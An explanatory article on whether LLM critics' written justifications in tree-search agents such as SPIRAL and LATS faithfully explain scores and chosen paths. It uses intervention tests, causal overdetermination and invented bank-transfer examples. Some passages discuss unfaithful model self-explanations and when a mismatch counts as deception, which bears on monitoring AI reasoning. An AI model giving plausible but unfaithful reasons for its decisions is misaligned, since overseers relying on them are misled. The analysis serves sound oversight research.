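# Do an LLM critic's written justifications faithfully explain why a planning agent chose its path?

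## How a search agent uses a critic

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one into an agent by letting its output trigger actions, such as calling a calendar service or editing a file, and feeding the results back into its input. The simplest agents take one step after another and never go back. A search agent explores several possible action sequences before it commits to one, so it needs a way to distinguish promising partial plans from poor ones. In many designs since 2023, a separate call to a language model, known as the critic, does this. The critic reads a partial plan and returns a score, which is a number or verdict that the search algorithm can use. It often also writes a justification, which is a reason for the score in prose.

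A critic's written justifications seem to explain why an agent chose its plan, because they are readable and appear beside the scores that steer the search. A justification is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the decision it explains. Whether critics' justifications are faithful depends first on the order in which the critic writes its score and justification, and on where the text goes afterwards.

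### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, using all the text so far. The system picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text x₁ … xₙ is therefore a product, which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, take as their starting point:

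P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each token can depend only on the tokens to its left. If a critic writes "0.8" and then an explanation, the model generates the explanation with 0.8 already in its input, so the explanation cannot have influenced the number. If the critic writes the explanation first, the explanation can influence the number, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it does.

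When a model writes left to right, an early mistake can also ruin the whole attempt. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 hard rounds of the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. When GPT-4 wrote out its intermediate steps in one pass, it succeeded 4% of the time. About 60% of these attempts had already failed after the first step, or roughly the first three words (such as "4 + 9"). When the same model instead proposed several possible steps at each level, judged them, and kept the five best, it succeeded 74% of the time.

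### The search tree

That procedure is a search through a tree. The root is the task as the user gave it. Every other node is a partial plan, and the branch leading to it is the action that extends its parent. With five options at each of six steps, there are 15,625 complete plans. That is too many to try when each trial takes several model calls, so the algorithm has to choose which branches to explore.

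Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that earlier made its name in computer Go, decides this by keeping statistics. It repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm walks down the tree, always taking the child that scores highest on a formula given below, until it reaches a node that it can extend.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new child there. In a search agent, a model call known as the planner proposes the action.
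3. **Evaluation.** It estimates how good the new node is. Game-playing programs traditionally did this by playing random moves to the end and recording the result. Search agents can ask a critic instead.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the estimate to the running total of every node on the path back to the root, and raises each of their visit counts by one.

The usual formula for selection is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. For a child i of a parent p:

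UCTᵢ = vᵢ / cᵢ + C × √(ln cₚ / cᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the total reward the child has accumulated, cᵢ is the number of times the search has visited it, cₚ is the number of visits to the parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and C is a constant the designer sets. The first term is the child's average reward. The second is a bonus that is large when the search has visited the parent often but this child rarely.

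The two terms can favor different children. In this example, a parent has ten visits and C = 1.5. Child A has six visits and an average reward of 0.70; child B has three visits and an average of 0.50. A's bonus is about 0.93 and B's about 1.31, so A's total is 1.63 and B's is 1.81. The search picks B despite its lower average because B has fewer visits. A visit to a node therefore doesn't prove that the critic scored it highly.

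The formula contains only numbers, so text can affect selection only by changing one of them or by changing which children exist. The stored tree, with its actions, scores, visit counts and values, is the search record. An investigator can consult two documents about why the agent acted as it did, the search record and the justifications.

### SPIRAL, a planner with a critic inside

*SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that plans sequences of calls to software tools. The work comes from IBM and Vanderbilt University and appeared in the proceedings of AAAI 2026, a large general AI conference. It is a good example because the longer version of the paper includes the algorithm and the prompts for all of the agent's parts.

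SPIRAL uses a single language model, with different prompts, as planner, simulator and critic. The planner receives descriptions of the available tools and the plan so far, and writes one line of code that either calls the next tool or declares the task finished. The simulator then invents a plausible one-line result for that call, because SPIRAL runs no real tools while it searches. The critic receives the user's request and the whole partial plan, with instructions to consider whether the plan is coherent, making progress and likely to succeed.

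The critic's score makes up part of the reward that the search sends back up the tree:

R = α × (base heuristic) + (1 − α) × (critic's score)

The base heuristic checks whether the action is valid, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the two parts count equally. They set C to 1.5 and allow 50 iterations of the four steps. The planner runs with a little randomness, while the critic and simulator run with none to make their outputs repeatable.

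One of the requests in their tests was to organise an online meeting with a Dr John Smith about migraine treatment and to record the conversation. A model without search organised the meeting, then called a separate tool for attending meetings, which the task did not need, and then recorded. SPIRAL left the superfluous call out. Zhang and colleagues explain that the planner might well propose attending, but that the critic would rate the step poorly and the search would turn elsewhere. Put invented numbers on it: if the base heuristic gives 1 to both options and the critic gives 0.3 to attending and 0.9 to recording, the rewards are 0.65 and 0.95. The gap of 0.6 between the critic's scores has shrunk to 0.3 in the reward, though it still favours recording. (Their explanation is in the conditional, an inference from how the system works. It may be right, but it is not a reading of a logged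 score.)

The published pseudocode descends to a leaf and adds a single child. Repeating only this step would produce a chain without branches, but the accompanying diagram shows branches, so in practice a node must be able to have more than one child.

The critic must answer on a single line with the label "Score" and a number from 0.0 to 1.0, then a vertical bar, then the label "Justification" and a brief explanation. The critic therefore writes the score before it begins to explain it.

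The algorithm then puts the score into the reward formula and backpropagates the result. After the last iteration, it returns the path with the best statistics. None of these steps uses the justification. The planner does not see it either, because its prompt includes the plan so far, which consists of actions and simulated results, but nothing the critic wrote. SPIRAL as published would therefore return the same plan if every justification were deleted as soon as the critic finished writing it. Asking for a justification could in principle shift the score a little, since the request is in the critic's prompt, but the critic writes the justification itself after the score, too late to affect it.

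Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the design gives users a "clear audit trail", and they describe the critic's scores and justifications as "a direct window" into the agent's preference for some paths over others. This has some basis for the scores, since the search uses them and the system does worse when uniform rewards replace them. It does not follow that the written justifications also explain the agent's preference.

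### Where the critic's text goes

SPIRAL's arrangement is one of several. For judging explanations, it is useful to sort these systems by how they use the critic's text. The text can go into a log that no other part of the system reads. It can come before the score, as reasoning that ends in the number. It can also go to the planner, which reads it before proposing or choosing an action. Some systems do more than one of these.

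The published SPIRAL algorithm does not use the critic's reflections. Zhang and colleagues write that a user can inspect them at each step, so the system presumably keeps them as a log.

In Tree of Thoughts, the framework that Yao and colleagues tested on the Game of 24, the critic reasons about a partial solution before giving it a value, either a number or a class. In the Game of 24, the classes are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", and the reasoning can be a quick trial (5 + 5 + 14 = 24) or a remark that the remaining numbers are too small. The system samples this judgement three times for each candidate. For creative writing, where a passage has no obvious numerical value, Yao and colleagues instruct the critic to analyse five plans together and then conclude which is most promising, and they take five such votes. The search uses the values and votes, but the next call receives only the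 problem and the solution so far, without the critic's reasoning.

LATS, the agent that Zhou and colleagues built, is explicit about the order. Its critic must give its "reasoning and analysis in detail" and then, on the last line, state a correctness score from 1 to 10. That is close to the reverse of SPIRAL's format. The search does not use this score alone, however. LATS blends it with a measure of how often the model proposes the same action when sampled repeatedly:

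V = λ × (critic's score) + (1 − λ) × (self-consistency score)

The weight λ is 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24, and 0.8 for programming and online shopping. Even if the written reasoning fully determined the critic's score, that reasoning would account for only part of a node's initial value. Rewards from the environment later change that value.

LATS also produces a second kind of text, which does reach the planner. When an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection, a short lesson about what went wrong and what to try next. Later prompts to both the planner and the critic include the failed attempts and these reflections. In one printed example, a shopper with a $30 budget ended up with a $100 box of snacks. The reflection identifies the overspending and proposes a different search, and the critic's score of 5 comes after it.

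In *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024), a system for repairing faults in software, the critic produces a value and an explanation. The value goes into a version of UCT with two extra terms, one that favours nodes near the root and one that penalises depth. The explanation goes to the planner, which reads it when the search returns to the parent node to try a different action, so it can shape what the planner does next. In one case, the planner had edited some code, run tests that passed, and declared the job done. The critic gave this a low value and pointed to tests that might be missing. On the second try, the planner wrote new tests, which failed, and the edits that followed fixed the fault. Antoniades and colleagues also report that without such feedback the planner tended to repeat nearly the same action. Their formula for the critic's output does not specify whether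 the model writes the value or the explanation first, so we cannot tell from it whether the explanation could have shaped the value.

*Dancing with Critiques* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes PANEL, a method for step-by-step scientific and mathematical reasoning that uses critiques instead of numerical scores. A critique is a set of written comments, with or without a score, that another model call may read. In PANEL, a model generates five candidates for the next step, critiques each one, then reads all the critiques and picks a candidate. An ordinary search would pick the candidate with the highest score. However, the critique prompts require a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" first, followed by an explanation if the verdict is "incorrect" and an empty critique otherwise. If the model marks all five candidates correct, it has to choose among them with five identical verdicts and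 no comments.

The last system, Reflexion, is not a tree search, but the reflections in LATS are based on those in Reflexion. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent makes a complete attempt at a task, and an evaluator scores it. The evaluator may be a language model, a set of software tests or a simple rule, such as one that flags an agent for taking more than 30 actions. A language model then writes a reflection on the attempt, which the agent reads before starting over. The agent's memory usually holds one to three reflections. In one household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and failed. According to the reflection, it should have looked for the lamp first, and the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

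"The critic's explanation" can mean different things in different systems. In SPIRAL, the justification is a comment on a score that already exists. In Tree of Thoughts and LATS, the reasoning comes before the score and may have helped produce it. In SWE-Search, the explanation also serves as an instruction to the planner, and it can be very effective in that role without correctly explaining why the critic gave a low score.

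Nearly all of these researchers believe that such text makes agents easier to understand. Yao and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of Tree of Thoughts, because its reasoning is in readable language. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about LATS. Antoniades and colleagues write that the explanations make the decision process more transparent, and Shinn and colleagues suggest that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intent before it uses a tool. The main experiments in these papers measure how many tasks the agents complete and, in some cases, at what cost, rather than whether the text makes the agents easier to understand.

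Suppose a SPIRAL-style critic gives a node in the search record a score of 0.3 and writes that the step repeats work already done. This justification explains why the agent avoided the step only if two things are true, and whether they are is an open question. First, the repetition must have lowered the score, so that the critic would have scored an otherwise identical step higher if it were not redundant. Second, the score must have affected the search, so that the agent would have chosen a different plan if the score had been high enough.

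## Plausible, sound and faithful reasons

Anyone with the plan can also check whether the step really repeats earlier work, without knowing how the agent runs. If it does, the justification is right about the plan, but this doesn't establish that it explains the score or the path, though readers may be tempted to assume so.

A critic's written justification can seem to answer any of three questions: why the critic gave this score, why the search took this path, and why the plan is good or bad. Each question requires different evidence. An investigator can explain the score by altering the plan and rerunning the critic, and the path by altering the score and rerunning the search. Judging the plan requires comparing it with the user's request and the facts.

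Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent into a landlord's account at Northgate Bank. The partial plan opens a transfer to Northgate, and the critic writes "Score 0.9: the plan names the right bank". This justification is true if the landlord banks at Northgate. It explains the score only if the bank's name raised the score, and it explains the agent's path only if the score then determined which plan the agent chose.

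### Three standards for a reason

A justification is plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

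Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness, since the ratings measure plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, yet the highlights never show what the system relied on. A critic whose justifications read well for good plans and badly for poor ones could help its users in the same way.

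Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to self-explanations, which are the reasons language models give for their own outputs and include a critic's justifications. They argue that training pushes models towards plausibility, because models learn from large amounts of human writing and then from human feedback, which makes them good at producing the kind of reason a person would give. Nothing comparable pushes them towards faithfulness, because nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on or check against.

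Plausibility and faithfulness can still go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them across language models, using GPT-4o to rate plausibility, though it urges caution because the sample was small. A user could not tell from even a strong correlation across models whether a particular convincing justification was faithful.

A justification is sound if it is true of the plan and sufficient to support the stated score. For example, if a plan names the right bank but transfers ten times the rent, the justification "the plan names the right bank" is true but does not sufficiently support a score of 0.9.

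A more demanding account of faithfulness comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper that first appeared in July 2025. Its subject is chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They set four requirements:

- The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that altering one can alter the answer.
- The answer must depend on the stated reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning merely dresses up.
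- The reasoning must be complete, in that it discloses every critical cause.
- It must be "sound", by which they mean that it follows the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The last requirement, soundness, fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strict, since a model may itself reason badly, but they also describe the four requirements as jointly necessary. For a critic, it is better to assess soundness separately, because a developer needs an accurate report of a bad reason to find the fault.

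They also estimated that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. The claim that SPIRAL's justifications form an audit trail is an assumption of the same kind.

No short text can describe everything that happens inside a large model, so any written explanation will fail a strict enough test of completeness. Jacovi and Goldberg call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. For instance, a critic's justifications might be reliable about missing steps but unreliable about redundant ones.

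### A test by intervention

A faithful justification gives the actual causes of a decision, so the natural test is an intervention, which changes one part of the process and holds the rest fixed. The decision should change when a feature cited in the justification changes, but not when an uncited one does. Agarwal and colleagues turn these expectations into two rates: how often the answer stays the same after a change to something the explanation presented as important, and how often it changes after a change to something presented as unimportant. Higher rates mean less faithful explanations.

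In one of their examples, a factor that affected the model's answer goes uncited. The question was whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Each explanation is passable by itself, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

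The same test works for planners. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, apply it to driving models that write their reasoning before they act. If such a model changes lanes and cites a fallen tree, it should drive straight on when an image editor removes the tree. They contrast this with checking that the reasoning matches the manoeuvre. Faithful reasoning must match, but a model could also settle on the manoeuvre some other way and write reasoning to fit it.

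The second half of the test needs some care because many uncited features would change the score if an investigator altered them enough. A transfer with no amount would score badly, and so would a plan written in gibberish, yet nobody expects the critic to mention that the plan has an amount and is legible. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses a fairer comparison, defining unfaithfulness as the gap between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that truly were. To estimate the real influences, Matton has a second language model rewrite the input with one concept changed, so that the new version still reads naturally. This matters because a clumsy edit can change a score just by making the text look odd.

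### One line, four cases

In the rent example, suppose that the plan's code also contains the comment "carefully verified", which has no bearing on whether the payment will go through. An investigator makes two edits, one at a time. The first replaces Northgate with a bank whose name is quite different, and the second deletes the comment. Depending on how the critic works, the same line, "Score 0.9: the plan names the right bank", could go with any of these results (all of the scores are invented):

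| What is really going on | Original plan | Different bank | Comment deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is right, but only the comment moved the score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The bank is wrong, but its name moved the score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The bank is right and moved the score a little; the comment moved it a lot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The bank is right and moved the score, but the score did not affect the path | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

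When only the comment affects the score, the justification is true of the plan but does not faithfully explain the score. A user who looks up the landlord's details will find that the bank is correct and may well trust the critic more. That trust is misplaced, because the next plan with the comment will also score 0.9, whichever bank it pays.

In the wrong-bank example, by contrast, the justification is false but faithful. Say the landlord's account is at Northgate Building Society, a separate institution, and the critic raised its score to 0.9 because "Northgate Bank" looked like a match. A user who relied on a justification citing that match would send the rent to the wrong place, but the justification accurately explains the score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not depend on correct answers, because people need explanations of a model's errors at least as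 much as of its successes.

This case also shows how easily an investigator can choose an uninformative edit. Changing "Northgate Bank" to "Northgate Building Society" corrects the plan, but the score stays at 0.9 because both names look like a match to the critic. The investigator might wrongly conclude that the name has no influence on the score. To detect the influence, the investigator has to use a name that the critic would treat as a mismatch.

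Researchers disagree about what to call a justification that names a small cause and omits a larger one. In the table, the wrong bank lowers the plan's score by 0.1 and the missing comment lowers it by 0.5. The line is unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' standard because it leaves out a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that such omissions may show only that an explanation is incomplete. They argue that a model's computation is spread across a huge network, so any account of it in sentences has to compress and select. The dispute is mostly about experiments in which researchers plant a cue in the input and check whether the model mentions it.

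The critic gave only one reason for its 0.9, and most readers would take that to mean that the bank accounted for most of the score. The line is therefore misleading by Matton's definition, which goes by what an explanation implies, even though an omission isn't a false statement. It would be less misleading if it read "among other things, the plan names the right bank". The justification is best described as partly faithful, and its usefulness depends on how large the missing cause is. Here, a user who wanted to predict the critic's next score would do better to ignore the bank and look for the comment, which the justification leaves out.

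In the last row the critic behaves as one would hope, because its point about the bank is correct and moved the score, while the comment had no effect. But the justification still doesn't explain the path if the agent would have taken the plan anyway. SPIRAL's reward, which gives equal weight to a validity check and the critic's score, can produce this situation. Suppose the only rival is an invalid action, which gets 0 from the validity check and 0.9 from the critic, for a reward of 0.45. The rent plan gets 1 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.95. If the critic had given the rent plan 0, its reward would have been 0.5, still above the rival's 0.45. So if the agent chose on these rewards alone, it would have chosen the rent plan whatever score the critic gave that plan.

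### Two flaws, either of them enough

Suppose a plan names the wrong bank and also transfers ten times the rent. The critic writes "Score 0.2: the plan names the wrong bank", but it would give 0.2 to a plan with either flaw alone. When the investigator corrects only the bank and reruns the critic, the score stays at 0.2. By the simple test, the bank had no influence and the justification is unfaithful. But correcting only the amount also leaves the score at 0.2, so by the same test neither flaw had any influence, and the low score seems to have no cause. Correcting both raises the score to 0.9.

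This is called overdetermination, where two or more causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. In such cases, what lawyers call the but-for test (but for A, B would not have happened) fails. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the problem with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been removed, the test counts neither as a cause.

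One way to repair the test is to change both causes together. Under Halpern's definition, the match and the lightning jointly caused the fire, and each is part of that cause. Another way is to vary one cause with the other absent, which earlier versions of the definition allow and which makes each a cause in its own right. For the critic, that means starting from a plan with the correct amount and changing only the bank. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the bank can lower it. Under either repair, the justification did not invent its reason, but it is still incomplete because the amount would also have given the plan a low score.

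Work on the internals of language models uses a similar pair of tests. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes a set of internal features to see whether the answer becomes less likely, then keeps only those features to see whether they restore it. It also compares the results with those for random sets of the same size. A similar control would be useful for testing critics, because if any small change to a good plan lowered its score to 0.2, the drop after changing the bank would mean little.

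A harder problem arises when one cause acts before another can. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so under the but-for test her throw isn't a cause. If we assume that Billy didn't throw, the test correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause. But assuming that Suzy didn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause too, even though his rock never touched the bottle.

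A critic could check the bank first, give 0.2 if the bank is wrong, and look at the amount only if the bank is right. The plan with two flaws then gets 0.2, correcting either flaw alone leaves the score at 0.2, and correcting both raises it to 0.9. These are the same four scores as before, but here the amount did not affect the original score, so a justification that cited the amount would be wrong. We cannot distinguish the two critics by editing the plan and reading their scores.

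Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) analyse a case with the same structure in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. A bank checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. She would still have been refused if her credit had been good, or if she had been a man, since the bank would then have checked her credit. The cause can be identified by holding fixed what did not happen. Alice never failed a credit check, so she is compared with a man who didn't fail one either. He gets the loan, which shows that her sex caused the refusal and her credit played no part.

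To do the same for a critic, an investigator has to know which checks took place. If the critic returns only a score and a sentence, the investigator can't tell from outside. A developer could fix this by giving each check its own model call and recording the results. An investigator could then correct the bank while holding the amount check at "not run".

The number of combinations is another obstacle. Ten features that are each present or absent give 1,024 versions of a plan to score. Urbaniak and colleagues sample combinations instead of trying them all, and their method returns a degree of influence where older definitions give a yes or no. They acknowledge that sampling can miss a rare combination that matters. Recording the critic's exact score also helps. Correcting one of two flaws might raise the score from 0.2 to 0.35, and a critic that answers only "good" or "bad" would not show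 that improvement.

Overdetermination also affects tests of written reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed its answer in 0.1% of cases. Basu and Chakraborty consider whether the model had several independent routes to each answer, so that losing one made no difference, but reject this explanation because, they argue, it would require at least 1,000 routes.

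That argument reverses its inequality. Its premise is that with k sufficient routes, deleting a sentence changes the answer at most 1/k of the time. A rate of 0.1% then means that k is at most 1,000, and two routes are enough to bring the rate to zero, as the two flaws in the rent plan did. GPT-5.4's sentences may well have played no part in its answers, but the deletions don't show this. The same caution applies to the requirement of causal relevance in Barez and colleagues, who note that when a model loses one route to an answer, another can take over.

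### Unfaithful without lying

An unfaithful justification misinforms its reader, but it is not necessarily a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes intending someone else to accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs and intentions is contested, but MASK takes the view that they have beliefs in a meaningful sense. It also separates honesty from accuracy, because a model can be wrong without being dishonest.

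The critic whose score came from the comment "carefully verified" would be lying about the score only if it represented somewhere that the comment, not the bank, had moved the score, and then cited the bank to hide this. A simpler explanation is that it wrote "the plan names the right bank" because people write that sort of thing when they approve of a payment. The investigator's edits fit both explanations, since they show what moved the score but reveal nothing about intent. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) makes the same distinction in its grading instructions, under which an accidental mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer is not enough to count as deception.

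The critic that confused Northgate Bank with Northgate Building Society made a false statement about the plan. If the 0.9 was based on the same confusion, the statement was mistaken but faithful.

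## From the critic's score to the chosen path

A justification can fully explain a critic's score without explaining why the agent chose its plan, because the search combines that score with other numbers, most of which the critic doesn't control. The plan SPIRAL returns also depends on which actions the planner proposed, which of them were valid, how often the search visited each branch, how the later steps turned out, and the rule for selecting the final plan.

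### What else decides the path

A critic can score only what the planner proposes. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked SPIRAL to install a media player and play the film "example.mp4". The planner wrote "movie.mp4" instead, and the critic gave the plan a high score because playing a film seemed sensible. A faithful justification for that score would not explain the wrong filename, which came from the planner. The critic had no better option to favour unless the planner had also proposed the right filename on another branch.

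The search budget also affects which path the agent chooses. Another user listed eight errands, from installing Photoshop to paying an electricity bill, and SPIRAL installed Photoshop and declared the task complete. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 50 search rounds. The search spread them thinly over many possible first steps, and the best plan it found had a single errand and a moderately positive score. Even if the critic wrote that installing Photoshop was a reasonable start, and gave the score for that reason, its justification wouldn't explain why the agent stopped after one errand out of eight.

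Then there is the base heuristic, the validity check that SPIRAL averages with the critic's score. In this invented case, the critic prefers plan A, but A's latest action is invalid:

| | Base heuristic | Critic's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 |

B wins even though the critic scored A higher and, as with the rent plan, no critic score for B could have changed the result. If the heuristic is always 0 or 1, a valid action gets at least 0.50 and an invalid one at most 0.50, so the critic's score can never put an invalid action ahead of a valid one. A would win only if the designer lowered α, the weight on the heuristic, below about 0.23. The critic's justification for B may accurately explain the 0.6 score, but B won because A was invalid.

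While the search is still running, UCT's bonus for rarely visited branches can also override the critic. Take a parent with ten visits. Its child A has an average reward of 0.6 over seven visits, and its child B has an average of 0.4 over three. With SPIRAL's exploration constant of 1.5, the values are:

A: 0.6 + 1.5 × √(ln 10 / 7) ≈ 1.46

B: 0.4 + 1.5 × √(ln 10 / 3) ≈ 1.71

The search explores B next, even if the critic has written that B is a waste of time. B's own critic score counted only once in its total, at half weight, so cutting that score from 1 to 0 would lower B's average by only about 0.17. B's UCT value would still be at least 1.54, so the search would still choose B. If B's rewards continue to average 0.4, the search will visit B twice in a row before returning to A.

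The same dilution affects the final choice. If an early action has 25 visits, one of its 25 rewards came from the critic's score for that action, and the other 24 came from later steps. Raising the action's own score from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise its average by only 0.012. The score may have mattered more indirectly, by influencing early on how soon the search returned to that branch. But the critic's comment on the first step covers a small part of the average that the search used. Some of the other 24 rewards may not come from the critic, because in SPIRAL's pseudocode the search sends back a preset low value when it reaches a finished plan or its depth limit.

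Sometimes even the score of a single step is an average. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) scores each proposed subgoal by querying the critic five times, averaging the five scores, and adding a second reward signal. If each of the five answers came with a written justification, no single justification would explain the combined score in the tree.

When the rounds run out, a final rule selects the plan. SPIRAL's pseudocode returns the path with the "highest value/visits", which most naturally means the highest average reward. Other programs that use Monte Carlo tree search return the most visited branch. The two rules can pick different actions even when the critic's scores and justifications are identical. If one action has a single visit with a reward of 0.95 and another has 30 visits averaging 0.85, the highest-average rule picks the first action, while the most-visited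 rule picks the second.

When a search discards weak candidates along the way, its rule for discarding them also affects which path is chosen. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Game of 24, starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8. After one step, the evaluator scores the remaining numbers 7, 8 and 12 at 82, 7, 8 and 2 at 80, and 4, 7 and 1 at 76. Only the last set can reach 24 (7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24). A search that keeps the best two candidates discards it, while one that keeps three does not. The comment "these numbers look too small" might faithfully explain the score of 76, but it would not explain why that score led the search to discard the set. Qian and colleagues' method discards a candidate only when it trails the leader by more than a margin set from earlier runs. With the same scores and a margin of at least six points, the correct set survives.

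Some agents act much more directly on the critic's verdict. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested a design with no search tree. At every turn, one model proposes four or eight actions, a second model picks the one it judges best, and the agent carries it out. This raised accuracy on long computer-terminal tasks by 5–10%. Because the design has no bonus, averaging or extraction rule, an accurate explanation of the second model's choice would also explain which proposal the agent carried out. It wouldn't explain why the first model proposed those actions.

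### What SPIRAL's own tests show

Zhang and colleagues did test whether the critic's scores matter. They replaced SPIRAL's rewards with uniform ones, so that the search treated all valid plans as equally good. The tasks came from two collections, DailyLifeAPIs (everyday errands) and HuggingFace (chains of machine-learning tools), and the accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Model | Tasks | Full SPIRAL | Uniform rewards |
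|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DailyLifeAPIs | 98.35% | 88.27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HuggingFace | 97.44% | 89.12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | DailyLifeAPIs | 83.30% | 79.01% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HuggingFace | 93.04% | 74.44% |

Accuracy fell in all four cases, by between 4 and 19 percentage points. The smallest drop is within the variation between runs, but the other three are well outside it. So the scores matter on average, but not for every task. With uniform rewards, Llama 3.3 still solved 88% or more of the tasks, so it could usually reach a correct plan without the critic's preferences. Removing the simulator lowered accuracy more on the HuggingFace tasks, to 69.48% with Llama 3.3 and 55.28% with Llama 4. So a filename that the simulator invents can affect the final plan as much as a verdict from the critic.

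Zhang and colleagues also varied α from 0, where only the critic's score counts, to 1, where only the validity check counts. They report that both extremes did significantly worse than 0.5, but they give no accuracies. If that is right, an agent that followed only its critic's preferences would plan worse than SPIRAL does.

Both tests change how the search uses the scores but leave the justifications the critic writes after them unchanged, so neither test provides evidence about the justifications. Even for the scores, the drop in accuracy is evidence only across many tasks and can't establish that a particular score decided a particular plan.

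A case study could do that if it included the search record. In the migraine example, Zhang and colleagues only infer how the critic would have rated the superfluous call to "attend" the meeting. They reason in the same way about a user who wanted to highlight only the Red Delicious apples in a picture, saying that the critic would give a higher score to a plan that singled out that variety. The call in the migraine example may also be missing because the planner never proposed it. SPIRAL's planner runs with very little randomness, so it may well have gone straight from organising to recording, leaving the critic nothing to reject. If the search record contains a node for attending, with a low score and few visits, it becomes plausible that the critic helped keep the call out of the plan. If there is no such node, the critic played no part in leaving it out.

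### How accurate the critic has to be

A search can follow its critic's scores closely and still end up with a bad plan. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to outperform simpler methods, such as writing several complete programs and taking the one with the highest score. They built artificial evaluators that looked up the right answer and then reported the opposite score at a controlled rate. On database queries and school mathematics, tree search did worse than the simpler methods when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform them.

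The language models of the time mostly fell short of that. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher in about 76% of pairs on the database tasks, but in 93.8% on the school mathematics. These evaluators gave no reasons. The score was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct, and this alone was enough to guide a search.

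Chen and colleagues also looked at 25 database problems that tree search failed to solve even with a perfect evaluator, but that a method of revising complete programs did solve. In 12 of them, the search had chosen the wrong partial plan from several with the same score. Early in a search, before any correct program has been found, every step may score 0. The tie-breaking rule then determines the path, so even a faithful explanation of the scores would not explain why that path was chosen.

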